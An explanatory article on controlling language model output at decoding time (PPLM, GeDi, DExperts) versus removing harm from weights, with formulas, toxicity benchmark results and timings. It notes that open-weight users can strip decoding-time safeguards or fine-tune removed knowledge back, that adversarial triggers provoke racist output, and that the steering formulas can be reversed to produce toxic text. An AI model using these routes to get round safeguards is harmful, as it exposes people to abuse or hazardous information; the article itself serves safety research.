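# Controlling a language model's output versus removing harm from its weights when the weights are public

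## What is the difference between controlling a model's output and changing its weights?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Those collections contain slurs, threats, and technical information that could help somebody do serious damage, and some of this can reappear in what the model writes. People who want to prevent that can leave the model as it is and intervene in the choice of each word as it generates text. Or they can change the model itself so that the harmful tendency or dangerous information is gone, or at least hard to bring back.

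The choice between controlling a model's output and changing its weights matters most when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because whoever downloads it also controls the software that selects its words.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

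A language model takes text from a user, called the prompt, and runs it through a long calculation. The weights are the numbers that govern this calculation, and they determine how the model behaves. The larger gpt-oss model has about 116.8 billion of them. Training sets the weights automatically by adjusting them over and over on examples, and most of the computing goes into a first stage called pre-training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). After training, the weights stay fixed, and a prompt changes only temporary values inside the network.

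The calculation ends in one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The temperature T is a setting that equals 1 by default.

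The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of next-word probabilities. After the words "So long and thanks for", its hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If these four words were the whole vocabulary, logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 would produce those probabilities. The exponentials of the logits are 5.47, 4.14, 1.88 and 1, which add up to 12.49, and dividing 5.47 by 12.49 gives the 0.44 for "all".

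The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It has a 44% chance of picking "all". If it does, it adds "all" to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the model to get new logits, which give "the" the highest probability, 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

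Decoding turns the model's scores into text without changing its weights, and there are many ways to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At T = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.58 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities together pass some threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would drop "that" and share its 8 percent among the other three words. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) treats temperature, nucleus sampling and many other methods as adapters, which are functions that adjust the model's next-token probabilities.

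### Two places to intervene

For a given prompt, the weights determine the logits, and the decoding rule turns the logits into text. Someone who wants different text from the same prompt can change the weights or the decoding rule.

Decoding-time control changes how the next token is chosen during generation and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The base model is the pretrained model whose output someone wants to control or whose weights they want to change. Suppose "all" were an offensive word in the example above. Subtracting 2 from its logit just before the softmax would cut its probability from 0.44 to about 0.10 and raise the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.53. Removing the subtraction would restore the original probabilities exactly.

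In the general form that Welleck and colleagues give, the aim is to sample from the model's own distribution multiplied by a criterion:

q(y) ∝ p(y | x) · c(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete output, p is the base model's probability for y, and c(y) is a score that is high for text with the wanted property and low for text without it. The symbol ∝ means the products still need rescaling to add up to one. If c measures how inoffensive a text is, offensive outputs become rare without any retraining.

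The difficulty is that c applies to a finished text, while the program has to choose tokens from left to right, before the rest of the text exists. Any practical method needs a way to judge a fragment by the text likely to follow it. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, three methods from around 2020, do this in different ways.

Weight-level removal means changing the weights so that a behaviour or a body of knowledge is absent or hard to recover. In the toy example, the logit of "all" would be lower than 1.70 under greedy decoding, nucleus sampling or any other rule. The usual tool is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model polite or good at law, but it is not in itself a safety method, because it can also make a polite model rude.

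Unlearning is the main family of removal methods. It typically uses a forget set, which holds the texts whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds texts on which the model should stay as it was. The retain set is needed because a model's weights are not separated by topic, so an adjustment that damages what the model can say about one virus may easily damage what it can say about biology in general.

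*REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) made a similar distinction between ways of making a model less offensive: "data-based" methods, which train the model further, and "decoding-based" methods, which change only the generation strategy. It noted that decoding-based methods have the practical advantage of avoiding the cost of more training.

Suppression means making an output less likely while the information behind it may remain in the model. Decoding-time control is always suppression because it leaves the weights unchanged. Changing the weights may remove the information, but it can also merely suppress the output. A fine-tuned model may be less likely to give a certain answer and still contain everything it would need to give it.

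In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) classify most unlearning methods for text-generating models as output control, alongside filters that block finished answers. They use "removal" in the strict sense to mean that the data had no influence on the weights. The most straightforward way to achieve this is to train a new model from scratch without those data, which is very expensive for a large model. "Weight-level removal" is therefore best understood as a method's aim, and whether the method achieves it has to be tested.

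One way to test whether a behaviour or piece of knowledge has been removed from a model's weights is to fine-tune the model and see whether it returns, which is called relearning. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much modification of the weights it can withstand. Researchers usually measure this in fine-tuning steps or in the number of tokens an attacker trains on. A safeguard that fails after a few dozen steps has little tamper resistance, even if the model behaved well before it was modified.

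Both kinds of intervention can also make the output less fluent, and changing the token probabilities too much makes it incoherent. A common check is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Lower perplexity is taken as a sign of more fluent text. If a model gave every token in a passage a probability of one in four, the passage would have a perplexity of 4; at one in fifty, it would be 50. The check is rough because repetitive text can also have very low perplexity.

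### Who runs the decoding

A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service its developer runs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that hidden instructions, filters and several models may come between the user's input and the text that comes back, and that the provider does not generally disclose how it decodes. Some services let customers set the temperature or a few similar options. Welleck and colleagues observe that providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, partly for security. Because the developer runs the decoding, a safeguard at that stage stays in place for as long as the developer wants.

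An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Michaelov and colleagues' definition also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to compute the complete probability distribution for any input. These are what a person needs to do their own decoding. The hardware need not be unusual. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and that the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

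Users of an open-weight model run the decoding themselves. A developer can publish a decoding-time safeguard alongside the weights, and an honest business may want to use it. OpenAI tells companies that build on gpt-oss that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. But these safeguards are separate software, so users can leave them out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call safeguards outside the model trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

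When someone downloads a model, they get any changes made to its weights, but they can also change the weights again by fine-tuning them.

### Offensive wording and hazardous knowledge

The two approaches were developed to address different harms. Much of the early work on decoding-time control dealt with toxicity, such as insults, threats and slurs. In an example adapted from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a person asks a chatbot what to do tomorrow and gets a string of obscenities in reply. The harm lies in the wording, regardless of whether the reply is accurate, and a civil rewording would remove most of it.

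Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity has no agreed definition. Whether language is toxic depends largely on who is speaking and when. The word "queer" was long a slur, and many of the people it once targeted now use it to describe themselves. Researchers who need a numerical score often use Perspective API, an automated tool. Gehman and colleagues quote its definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

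Hazardous knowledge is a different problem, because the harm lies in what the model can tell someone. Weidinger and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One of their examples is telling a person how to cover up a crime. Such an answer can be polite and still cause harm, because the information is correct.

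Governments and developers worry most about knowledge related to weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, designed to stand in for this knowledge without revealing the sensitive parts. It is also hard to decide which knowledge counts as dangerous, because much of it has good uses. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point about the expert knowledge of medicine, biology and chemistry that language models learn from their training texts.

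Where to intervene depends partly on the kind of harm. A slur is a token or a short run of tokens, so a decoding rule can make it improbable during generation. Instructions for growing a pathogen may contain no objectionable words, which makes them much harder for a token-by-token rule to catch. A user who receives an unprovoked insult from a chatbot also has no reason to defeat the safeguard, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon does, and may be willing to spend time and money on it. The division is imperfect, since some people deliberately produce abuse in bulk, but it explains why a method can be good enough for one harm and nearly useless against the other.

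Decoding-time control works only while someone keeps it switched on. Removing a harmful behaviour or body of knowledge from the weights would not have this limitation, if it worked, but it is still an open question whether anyone can remove it thoroughly enough that it stays out after the weights are public.

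## How do PPLM, GeDi and DExperts steer a model without changing it?

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts appeared between 2019 and 2021, and their developers tested all three on GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each method leaves the base model unchanged and pairs it with a component that is cheaper to train and can distinguish, for example, toxic text from harmless text. The lower cost was a large part of the appeal. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced PPLM, puts the price of training one large model at $61,000. It also warns that fine-tuning a trained model on a small set of texts may destroy its existing abilities.

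The mathematical starting point is Bayes' rule. If y is a text and a is an attribute such as "positive" or "not toxic", then

p(y | a) ∝ p(y) · p(a | y)

Here p(y) is the probability the base model gives the text y, and p(a | y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that y has the attribute a. This is the general formula for decoding-time control again, with the classifier's estimate as the criterion.

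In principle, a program could sample from this distribution by generating sentences and discarding those that fail the classifier until one passes. Uber gives the example of waiting for a general-purpose model to write a sentence about politics, which could take exponentially long because there are so many other topics. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts avoid the wait by steering each token as the program generates it.

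### PPLM: shifting the stored history

GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The calculations for later tokens use the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) call this store the history, H. They chose to modify H because earlier text affects later predictions only through it.

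PPLM also needs a score for how strongly a text shows the attribute. For sentiment and toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier. At each position in the text, the base model produces a vector (a list of numbers) from which it computes the logits. The classifier averages these vectors and returns a probability for each class. The sentiment classifier has 1,025 parameters per class, while the GPT-2 model in these experiments has 345 million. The classifier can be this small because the base model has already done most of the processing needed to represent the text. Uber adds that recognising positive writing is easier than producing it.

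Since the vectors depend on the history, changing the history changes the classifier's score. PPLM finds a useful change by computing a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the history would raise the score fastest. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, as training does, but uses it to change the history instead of the weights. The history is a set of temporary values that the program discards once it has finished the text.

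The update is

ΔH ← ΔH + s · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

ΔH is the total change to the history so far, and it starts at zero. The step size s sets the strength of the control, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ sets how much that length affects the step. With γ = 1, the value for detoxification, every step has the same length. For each token it generates, PPLM takes 3 to 10 of these steps and then runs the model again with the shifted history, H + ΔH, to get new logits.

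The classifier should evaluate the text with the next token included, but the program has not picked that token yet, and a gradient cannot pass through the random sampling of a token. PPLM therefore feeds the model a blend of all the possible tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, in place of the next token. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimate is biased. PPLM also looks only one token ahead, so it can move the text towards the attribute but cannot plan a sentence around it.

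Text can score highly on the classifier without making sense. Uber notes that a program that optimised only for positivity could produce "great great great great great". PPLM limits this in two ways, both of which keep the output close to what the unmodified model would produce.

PPLM limits how far it moves the model's predictions partly through a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The penalty keeps the divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the shifted history small while PPLM's steps raise the classifier's score. Its coefficient is 0.01, which Dathathri and colleagues found worked well across tasks.

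The other brake is a weighted geometric mean. If p is the original distribution and p̃ is the one from the shifted history, PPLM samples the next token t from

p_new(t) ∝ p̃(t)^w · p(t)^(1−w)

with w usually between 0.8 and 0.95. This is a fairly gentle brake. At w = 0.9, the original model's part of the formula multiplies the weight of a token it gave a probability of 0.5 by 0.93. For a token it gave one chance in a million, the multiplier is 0.25. So if the shifted history strongly favours an odd word, the word can still get through.

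Setting the step size to zero restores the original model exactly. ΔH then stays at zero, so p̃ equals p, and their geometric mean is also p.

A larger step size steers the text more strongly, but too large a step makes it repetitive. Dathathri and colleagues gave the model the opening words "The potato" and steered it toward science. At a step size of 0.0001, it wrote an ordinary paragraph about the potato as a food. At 0.01, it brought in researchers from Johns Hopkins University and genetically engineered crops. At 0.05, it repeated the word "experiment" over and over. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced such repetition.

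For topics, PPLM can use a list of words instead of a trained classifier, as it did in the potato example. The score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives those words as the next token. The science list includes "hypothesis", "laws" and "microscope". Changing the history seems to shift the subject of the text, so that related words not on the list also become more likely. In one sample that opened with "The issue focused", the words "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list.

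Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a cruder method that multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and left the history unchanged. Human judges found 47.8% of PPLM's passages on topic, against 35.7% for the cruder method. PPLM also generated several passages at a time and kept those with the best scores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient steps. In a separate test that does, the unmodified model was on topic 11.1% of the time. The gradient steps alone raised this to 46.9%, while generating several passages and choosing among them raised it only to 15.8%.

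To detoxify a model's output, PPLM uses a classifier trained on toxic comments and moves the history in the direction that lowers the classifier's toxicity score. Dathathri and colleagues used ten steps per token with a step size of 0.02, and did not select among several passages. Users can also steer towards several attributes at once, such as politics and positive sentiment.

PPLM's classifier takes the base model's internal vectors as input, so it is specific to that model. For *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had to retrain the toxicity classifier to run PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2 with longer vectors.

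### GeDi: turning a language model into a classifier

A more direct approach is to leave the inside of the network alone and multiply each token's probability by the probability that the text would have the attribute with that token added:

p_new(t) ∝ p(t) · p(a | text so far + t)

Dathathri and colleagues tried this as a baseline for sentiment. Its drawback is the amount of computation. An ordinary classifier gives one result per text, so to compare every possible next token, it must run separately on the text with each one added. With gpt-oss's vocabulary, that would be 201,088 runs for each token of output.

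*GeDi*, short for "generative discriminator" (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), scores every possible next token with two runs of a class-conditional language model. Such a model is trained on texts that each begin with a control code, a label for the text's class. CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters, works this way. Given the code "Reviews Rating: 5.0", it continues with a favourable review, and given "Reviews Rating: 1.0", with an unfavourable one.

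The obvious use for a class-conditional model is to write text with the code for the class someone wants. GeDi uses it to judge another model's text instead. Suppose c is the code for the desired class, such as non-toxic text, and c̄ is the code for the undesired class. If a text is much more probable after c̄ than after c, it is probably toxic. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(c | y) = P(c) · p(y | c) / [P(c) · p(y | c) + P(c̄) · p(y | c̄)]

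Here y is the text so far with one candidate token added. P(c) and P(c̄) are the prior probabilities of the two classes, meaning how common each is before the text is considered. The term p(y | c) is the probability of y given the desired code, which is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens.

The saving in computation is possible because a language model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary in each run, whereas an ordinary classifier judges only one text. One run with the desired code c and one with the undesired code c̄ give the probability of every candidate next token under each code. The program already has the probabilities of the earlier tokens from previous steps, so after these two runs it only has to multiply and divide to get the class probability for each candidate. The base model still needs its own run, as it would without any control.

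GeDi then combines the class probability with the base model's prediction:

p_new(t) ∝ p(t) · P(c | text so far + t)^ω

The exponent ω (omega) sets the strength of the control. With ω = 1 this is plain Bayes' rule, and larger values push the text harder towards the desired class. Krause and colleagues recommend ω = 30. Length normalisation, another part of the calculation, makes the effect of this large exponent much milder in practice.

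The probability of a text is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the two codes accumulate. After a few dozen tokens, the class probability would often be very close to 0 or 1 whatever the next token was. To prevent this, GeDi raises p(y | c) and p(y | c̄) to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. This averages the evidence over the text, so each new token counts for less as the text grows. (The full formula also has a learned scale factor.)

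GeDi also removes some tokens entirely. It ranks the candidates by class probability and keeps tokens from the top down until their combined probability under p_new reaches a minimum, ρ (rho). It also keeps any other token whose class probability is above a threshold, τ (tau), and drops the rest. The recommended values are ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. The threshold keeps tokens that are clearly harmless, and the minimum ensures that some tokens remain when no candidate looks safe.

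### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", uses two fine-tuned language models instead of a classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tune an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the undesired one. For detoxification, they fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that none had.

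At each step, the program runs the base model, the expert and the anti-expert on the same text and combines their logits:

p_new = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The base model's logits are z, the expert's are z⁺, and the anti-expert's are z⁻. The number α (alpha) sets the strength, and Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 for detoxification after looking at the trade-off with fluency. Since the softmax function takes exponentials, adding and subtracting logits amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities. The formula is therefore equivalent to

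p_new(t) ∝ p(t) · (p⁺(t) / p⁻(t))^α

If the expert assigns a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does, DExperts multiplies the token's weight by 2^α, or 4 when α = 2. The weight stays the same if both models assign the token equal probability.

The expert in DExperts serves mainly to match the anti-expert's style, so that the difference between the two reflects toxicity. The base model could not fill this role, even though it already writes plenty of harmless text. Liu and colleagues do not assume that the expert is free of bias. Suppose "lol" is ten times as common in online comments, toxic and friendly alike, as in the base model's output. The expert and the anti-expert then give it the same probability, so their ratio is 1 and DExperts does not change its weight. If the base model took the expert's place, the ratio would be 0.1, and at α = 2 the method would cut the weight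 of this harmless word to a hundredth.

The version without an expert is still useful when someone has examples of toxic text but no matching harmless ones. Putting z in the place of z⁺ gives

p_new = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

Liu and colleagues found that this version still reduced toxicity but made the text somewhat less fluent and varied, which they attributed to the weaker contrast between the two models.

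The ratio causes trouble with very unlikely tokens. If the base model gives a token one chance in a thousand, the expert one in a hundred, and the anti-expert one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100. At α = 2 it becomes 10,000, and a word that hardly fits the sentence could become the most likely choice. To prevent this, DExperts first applies nucleus sampling (or a similar rule) to the base model's distribution and sets the logits of all tokens outside the nucleus to minus infinity. It then applies the other two models. The expert can change the ranking of the remaining tokens but cannot bring back one that the base model has ruled out. DExperts therefore has to pick a token from the nucleus even if every one of them leads to unpleasant text.

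The same two models can steer in either direction. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then used α = 3.2 for cheerful text and α = −3.2 for gloomy text. They also replaced the base model with BART, which can reproduce a sentence it receives, to see if DExperts could rewrite text in another style. At α = −3.5, "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." This was only a rough first attempt at rewriting, but it illustrates that the formula does not depend on whether a statement is true.

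### Three tokens through GeDi and DExperts

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". No list of offensive words would include "her", but as the next word here it probably leads to a description of violence. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "her", "his" and "the". The table below uses invented probabilities. To give GeDi and DExperts the same information, it uses the expert's distribution for GeDi's desired code and the anti-expert's for the undesired code.

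| | her | his | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert, or desired code | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Anti-expert, or undesired code | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GeDi's class probability | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| **GeDi, ω = 2** | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Ratio of expert to anti-expert | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| **DExperts, α = 2** | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| **DExperts without an expert, α = 2** | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
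| **Either method at strength 0** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

This example for GeDi assumes equal priors and treats the next token as the whole text. The class probability of "her" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. Squaring the three class probabilities gives 0.11, 0.44 and 0.36, and multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.056, 0.133 and 0.072. Dividing each product by their total, 0.261, gives the new token probabilities of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.28.

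For DExperts, the squared ratios for "her", "his" and "the" are 0.25, 4 and 2.25. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.125, 1.2 and 0.45, and dividing by their sum, 1.775, gives the new probabilities, 0.07, 0.68 and 0.25. DExperts has lowered the logit of "her" by 1.39 and raised the logits of "his" by 1.39 and "the" by 0.81.

At α = 0 in DExperts or ω = 0 in GeDi, the program leaves the base probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each one by a positive number to the power of zero, which is 1. Sampling from the full base distribution also requires turning off the steps that discard tokens. With truncation on, DExperts at α = 0 is ordinary nucleus sampling from the base model, and GeDi's filter would still remove tokens at ω = 0.

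In this example, no token has a class probability above the 0.8 threshold, so none passes the filter that way. The token with the highest class probability is "his", and its weighted probability of 0.51 already exceeds the required minimum of 0.2. GeDi would therefore drop the other two tokens and generate "his" with certainty.

DExperts moves the probabilities further than GeDi here, although both exponents are 2. But the example leaves out the earlier text, which affects GeDi's class probability. Suppose the earlier text is a hundred times as likely under the undesired code as under the desired one. Ignoring length normalisation, GeDi then gives 0.07, 0.67 and 0.25, almost the same as DExperts. If the earlier text is instead a hundred times as likely under the desired code, GeDi gives 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20. It hardly changes the probabilities in this case because all three class probabilities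 are close to 1. The strength of GeDi's correction therefore depends on the earlier text, while DExperts makes the same correction whenever its three models give the same next-token probabilities.

Length normalisation also makes a big difference. On a single token, the recommended ω = 30 would give "his" a probability of 0.97 and "her" almost zero. At the twentieth token of a text that had been neutral until then, with a learned scale factor of 1, the same choice would have probabilities of 0.28, 0.47 and 0.25, which is milder than ω = 2 on a single token. The values of ω and α therefore can't be compared to tell which method steers harder.

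### What each method needs from the base model

PPLM needs the most access of the three. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that it requires the full model and backpropagation at each step. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use PPLM, but a customer of a closed model cannot.

GeDi and DExperts need only the base model's scores for the next token, and DExperts can work with only some of those scores. Liu and colleagues used it on GPT-3 Ada, a closed model, through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which returned log probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Log probabilities work as well as logits in the formula because the two differ by a number that is the same for every token, which the softmax function cancels out. The researchers added the correction from their own expert and anti-expert, sampled one of the 100 tokens,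 and sent the longer text back for the next step. Toxicity fell to about the same level as with GPT-2.

This worked even though the expert and anti-expert were versions of GPT-2. DExperts adds logits token by token, so the models need to share a vocabulary, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 Ada do, but they can otherwise differ, including in size. Neither method works through an API that returns only finished text, and *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* gives GPT-4 as an example of this problem.

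Researchers have since built many variations on these methods. FUDGE, from 2021, trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. BOLT adds adjustable numbers to the logits and tunes them for both fluency and the attribute, as *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) describes. Other methods change the network's internal values, as PPLM does, but they add a fixed vector and so avoid computing gradients for every token. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) takes this work as evidence that intervening only during text generation can substantially change a frozen model's behaviour.

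An, Park and colleagues (2026) object in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* that GeDi and DExperts still require training extra models. Their alternative, SWAI, replaces those models with a table of word statistics. They count how often each token occurs in texts with and without the wanted quality, such as politeness, and turn the counts into a score. At each step, SWAI takes the base model's most likely tokens and adds a fixed amount to the logits of the few with the highest scores. In a test on reading level with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the best amount was 1.5, which multiplies a token's probability relative to unboosted tokens by about 4.5.

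The table takes much less compute than an expert and an anti-expert, but it gives each token the same score in every context. "Her" would have the same score after "he grabbed" as after "he thanked". An anti-expert predicts the next token from all the text so far, so DExperts can lower the probability of "her" in one sentence and not in another.

The same formulas can steer a model toward a trait or away from it, so Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic. Liu and colleagues warn that theirs could generate hateful text automatically.

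## How well did decoding-time control work, and what did it cost?

In tests on GPT-2, the best decoding-time methods made toxic text much rarer, though the size of the reduction depends on who ran the test and how. Most of the results rely on one set of prompts and one automatic scorer, and the scorer's biases make some methods look better than they are.

### The RealToxicityPrompts test

RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, measures how often a model produces toxic text when it continues sentences from the web. They took 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. The model continues the prompt for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the continuation is toxic. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 77,000 of the prompts are non-toxic and about 22,000 are toxic.

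The model generates 25 continuations for each prompt, and each continuation gets a toxicity score. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, so it describes the worst case. The chance of a toxic continuation is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. This second measure is demanding, since a model would get 0.53 on it if only 3% of its continuations were toxic, at the same rate for every prompt.

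GPT-2 scored 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on the toxic ones. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored about the same, at 0.50 and 0.87.

Gehman and colleagues then compared further training of GPT-2 with decoding-time methods. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents lowered the chance of a toxic continuation on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. Banning a list of slurs and swearwords during generation barely helped (0.43), and raising the logits of tokens associated with harmless text did a little better (0.39). PPLM lowered the chance most, to 0.17. On toxic prompts, the chance was 0.49 with PPLM and 0.59 with further training.

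PPLM's lead is less secure than it looks, because PPLM had fewer chances to produce something toxic. It took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it instead of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, a score of 0.17 over 10 continuations would become 0.37 over 25. Real prompts differ in risk, so the actual score over 25 would be lower than 0.37, but it could easily be higher than the 0.23 for further training.

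No method reliably prevented toxic output. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, with or without detoxification, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The base model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used a larger version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the output.

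| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation by three quarters, left the variety of the text unchanged, and raised perplexity about as much as further training did. GeDi was the next most effective, but it more than doubled perplexity.

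The contrast between the expert and the anti-expert seems to account for most of the drop in toxicity. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from the non-toxic expert, the toxicity score only fell to 0.464. DExperts with only the anti-expert reached 0.191, at a perplexity of 52.02. The size of the two extra models mattered little. When both were the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the score was 0.118 and the perplexity 38.20. On GPT-3 Ada, DExperts lowered the score from 0.515 to 0.111.

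Liu and colleagues lowered toxicity to about the level of GeDi using an expert and an anti-expert trained on only about 40,000 tokens each. That is roughly 650 comments and takes about three minutes on one graphics processor. More data improved the result further. A small group could therefore plausibly build an anti-expert for its own idea of offensive language.

Liu and colleagues also asked paid raters to compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. Raters chose DExperts as the less toxic of the two more often than they chose any alternative it was paired with. The margin over plain GPT-2 was 10%, and raters found the two equally fluent. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, but the raters compared single continuations, most of which are harmless even without any control.

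Decoding-time control is weaker when the prompt favors the opposite of the intended output. DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94% with neutral prompts, but the share reached just 36% with prompts that had led GPT-2 to write only negative text.

The evidence on GeDi's fluency is mixed. Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 samples from each model. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, and linguistic quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. That quality rating is hard to reconcile with the perplexity of 60 that Liu and colleagues reported. The two teams generated text differently, however. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, while Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling. GeDi may suit the first setting better.

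### Why did PPLM do so badly?

Dathathri and colleagues had reported a much larger improvement from PPLM than this negligible drop from 0.520 to 0.518. They tested it on adversarial triggers, strings of text that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist output, and PPLM cut the share of toxic samples from 63.6% to 4.6%. It did less well on ordinary one-word prompts, where the toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

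The two tests differed in several ways. Dathathri and colleagues counted toxic samples, whereas Liu and colleagues counted prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Triggers designed to provoke abuse also leave more room for improvement than ordinary sentences do. The base model in the later test was more than twice as large and needed a new classifier. Liu and colleagues tried several step sizes on only 20 prompts and chose 0.20, ten times the original value.

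Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but a third test suggests that model size was not the problem. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM to a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters and trained a new classifier for it. The chance of a toxic continuation on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.25. The earlier result of 0.518 therefore probably reflects that particular set-up more than what PPLM can do. Still, because PPLM's results vary this much, it needs careful tuning for each new model.

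### Speed

In *GeDi*, Krause and colleagues timed the largest version of GPT-2 generating 256-token passages. It took 0.060 seconds per token without control, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. A whole passage therefore takes about 15 seconds without control, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar gap on continuations of up to 20 tokens. GPT-2 Large alone took 0.094 seconds, GeDi took 0.276, and DExperts took between 0.186 and 0.334, depending on the size of its extra models. PPLM took 25.39 seconds, about 270 times as long as GPT-2 Large alone. PPLM is therefore too slow for a chatbot with many users, whereas the overhead of GeDi or DExperts is tolerable.

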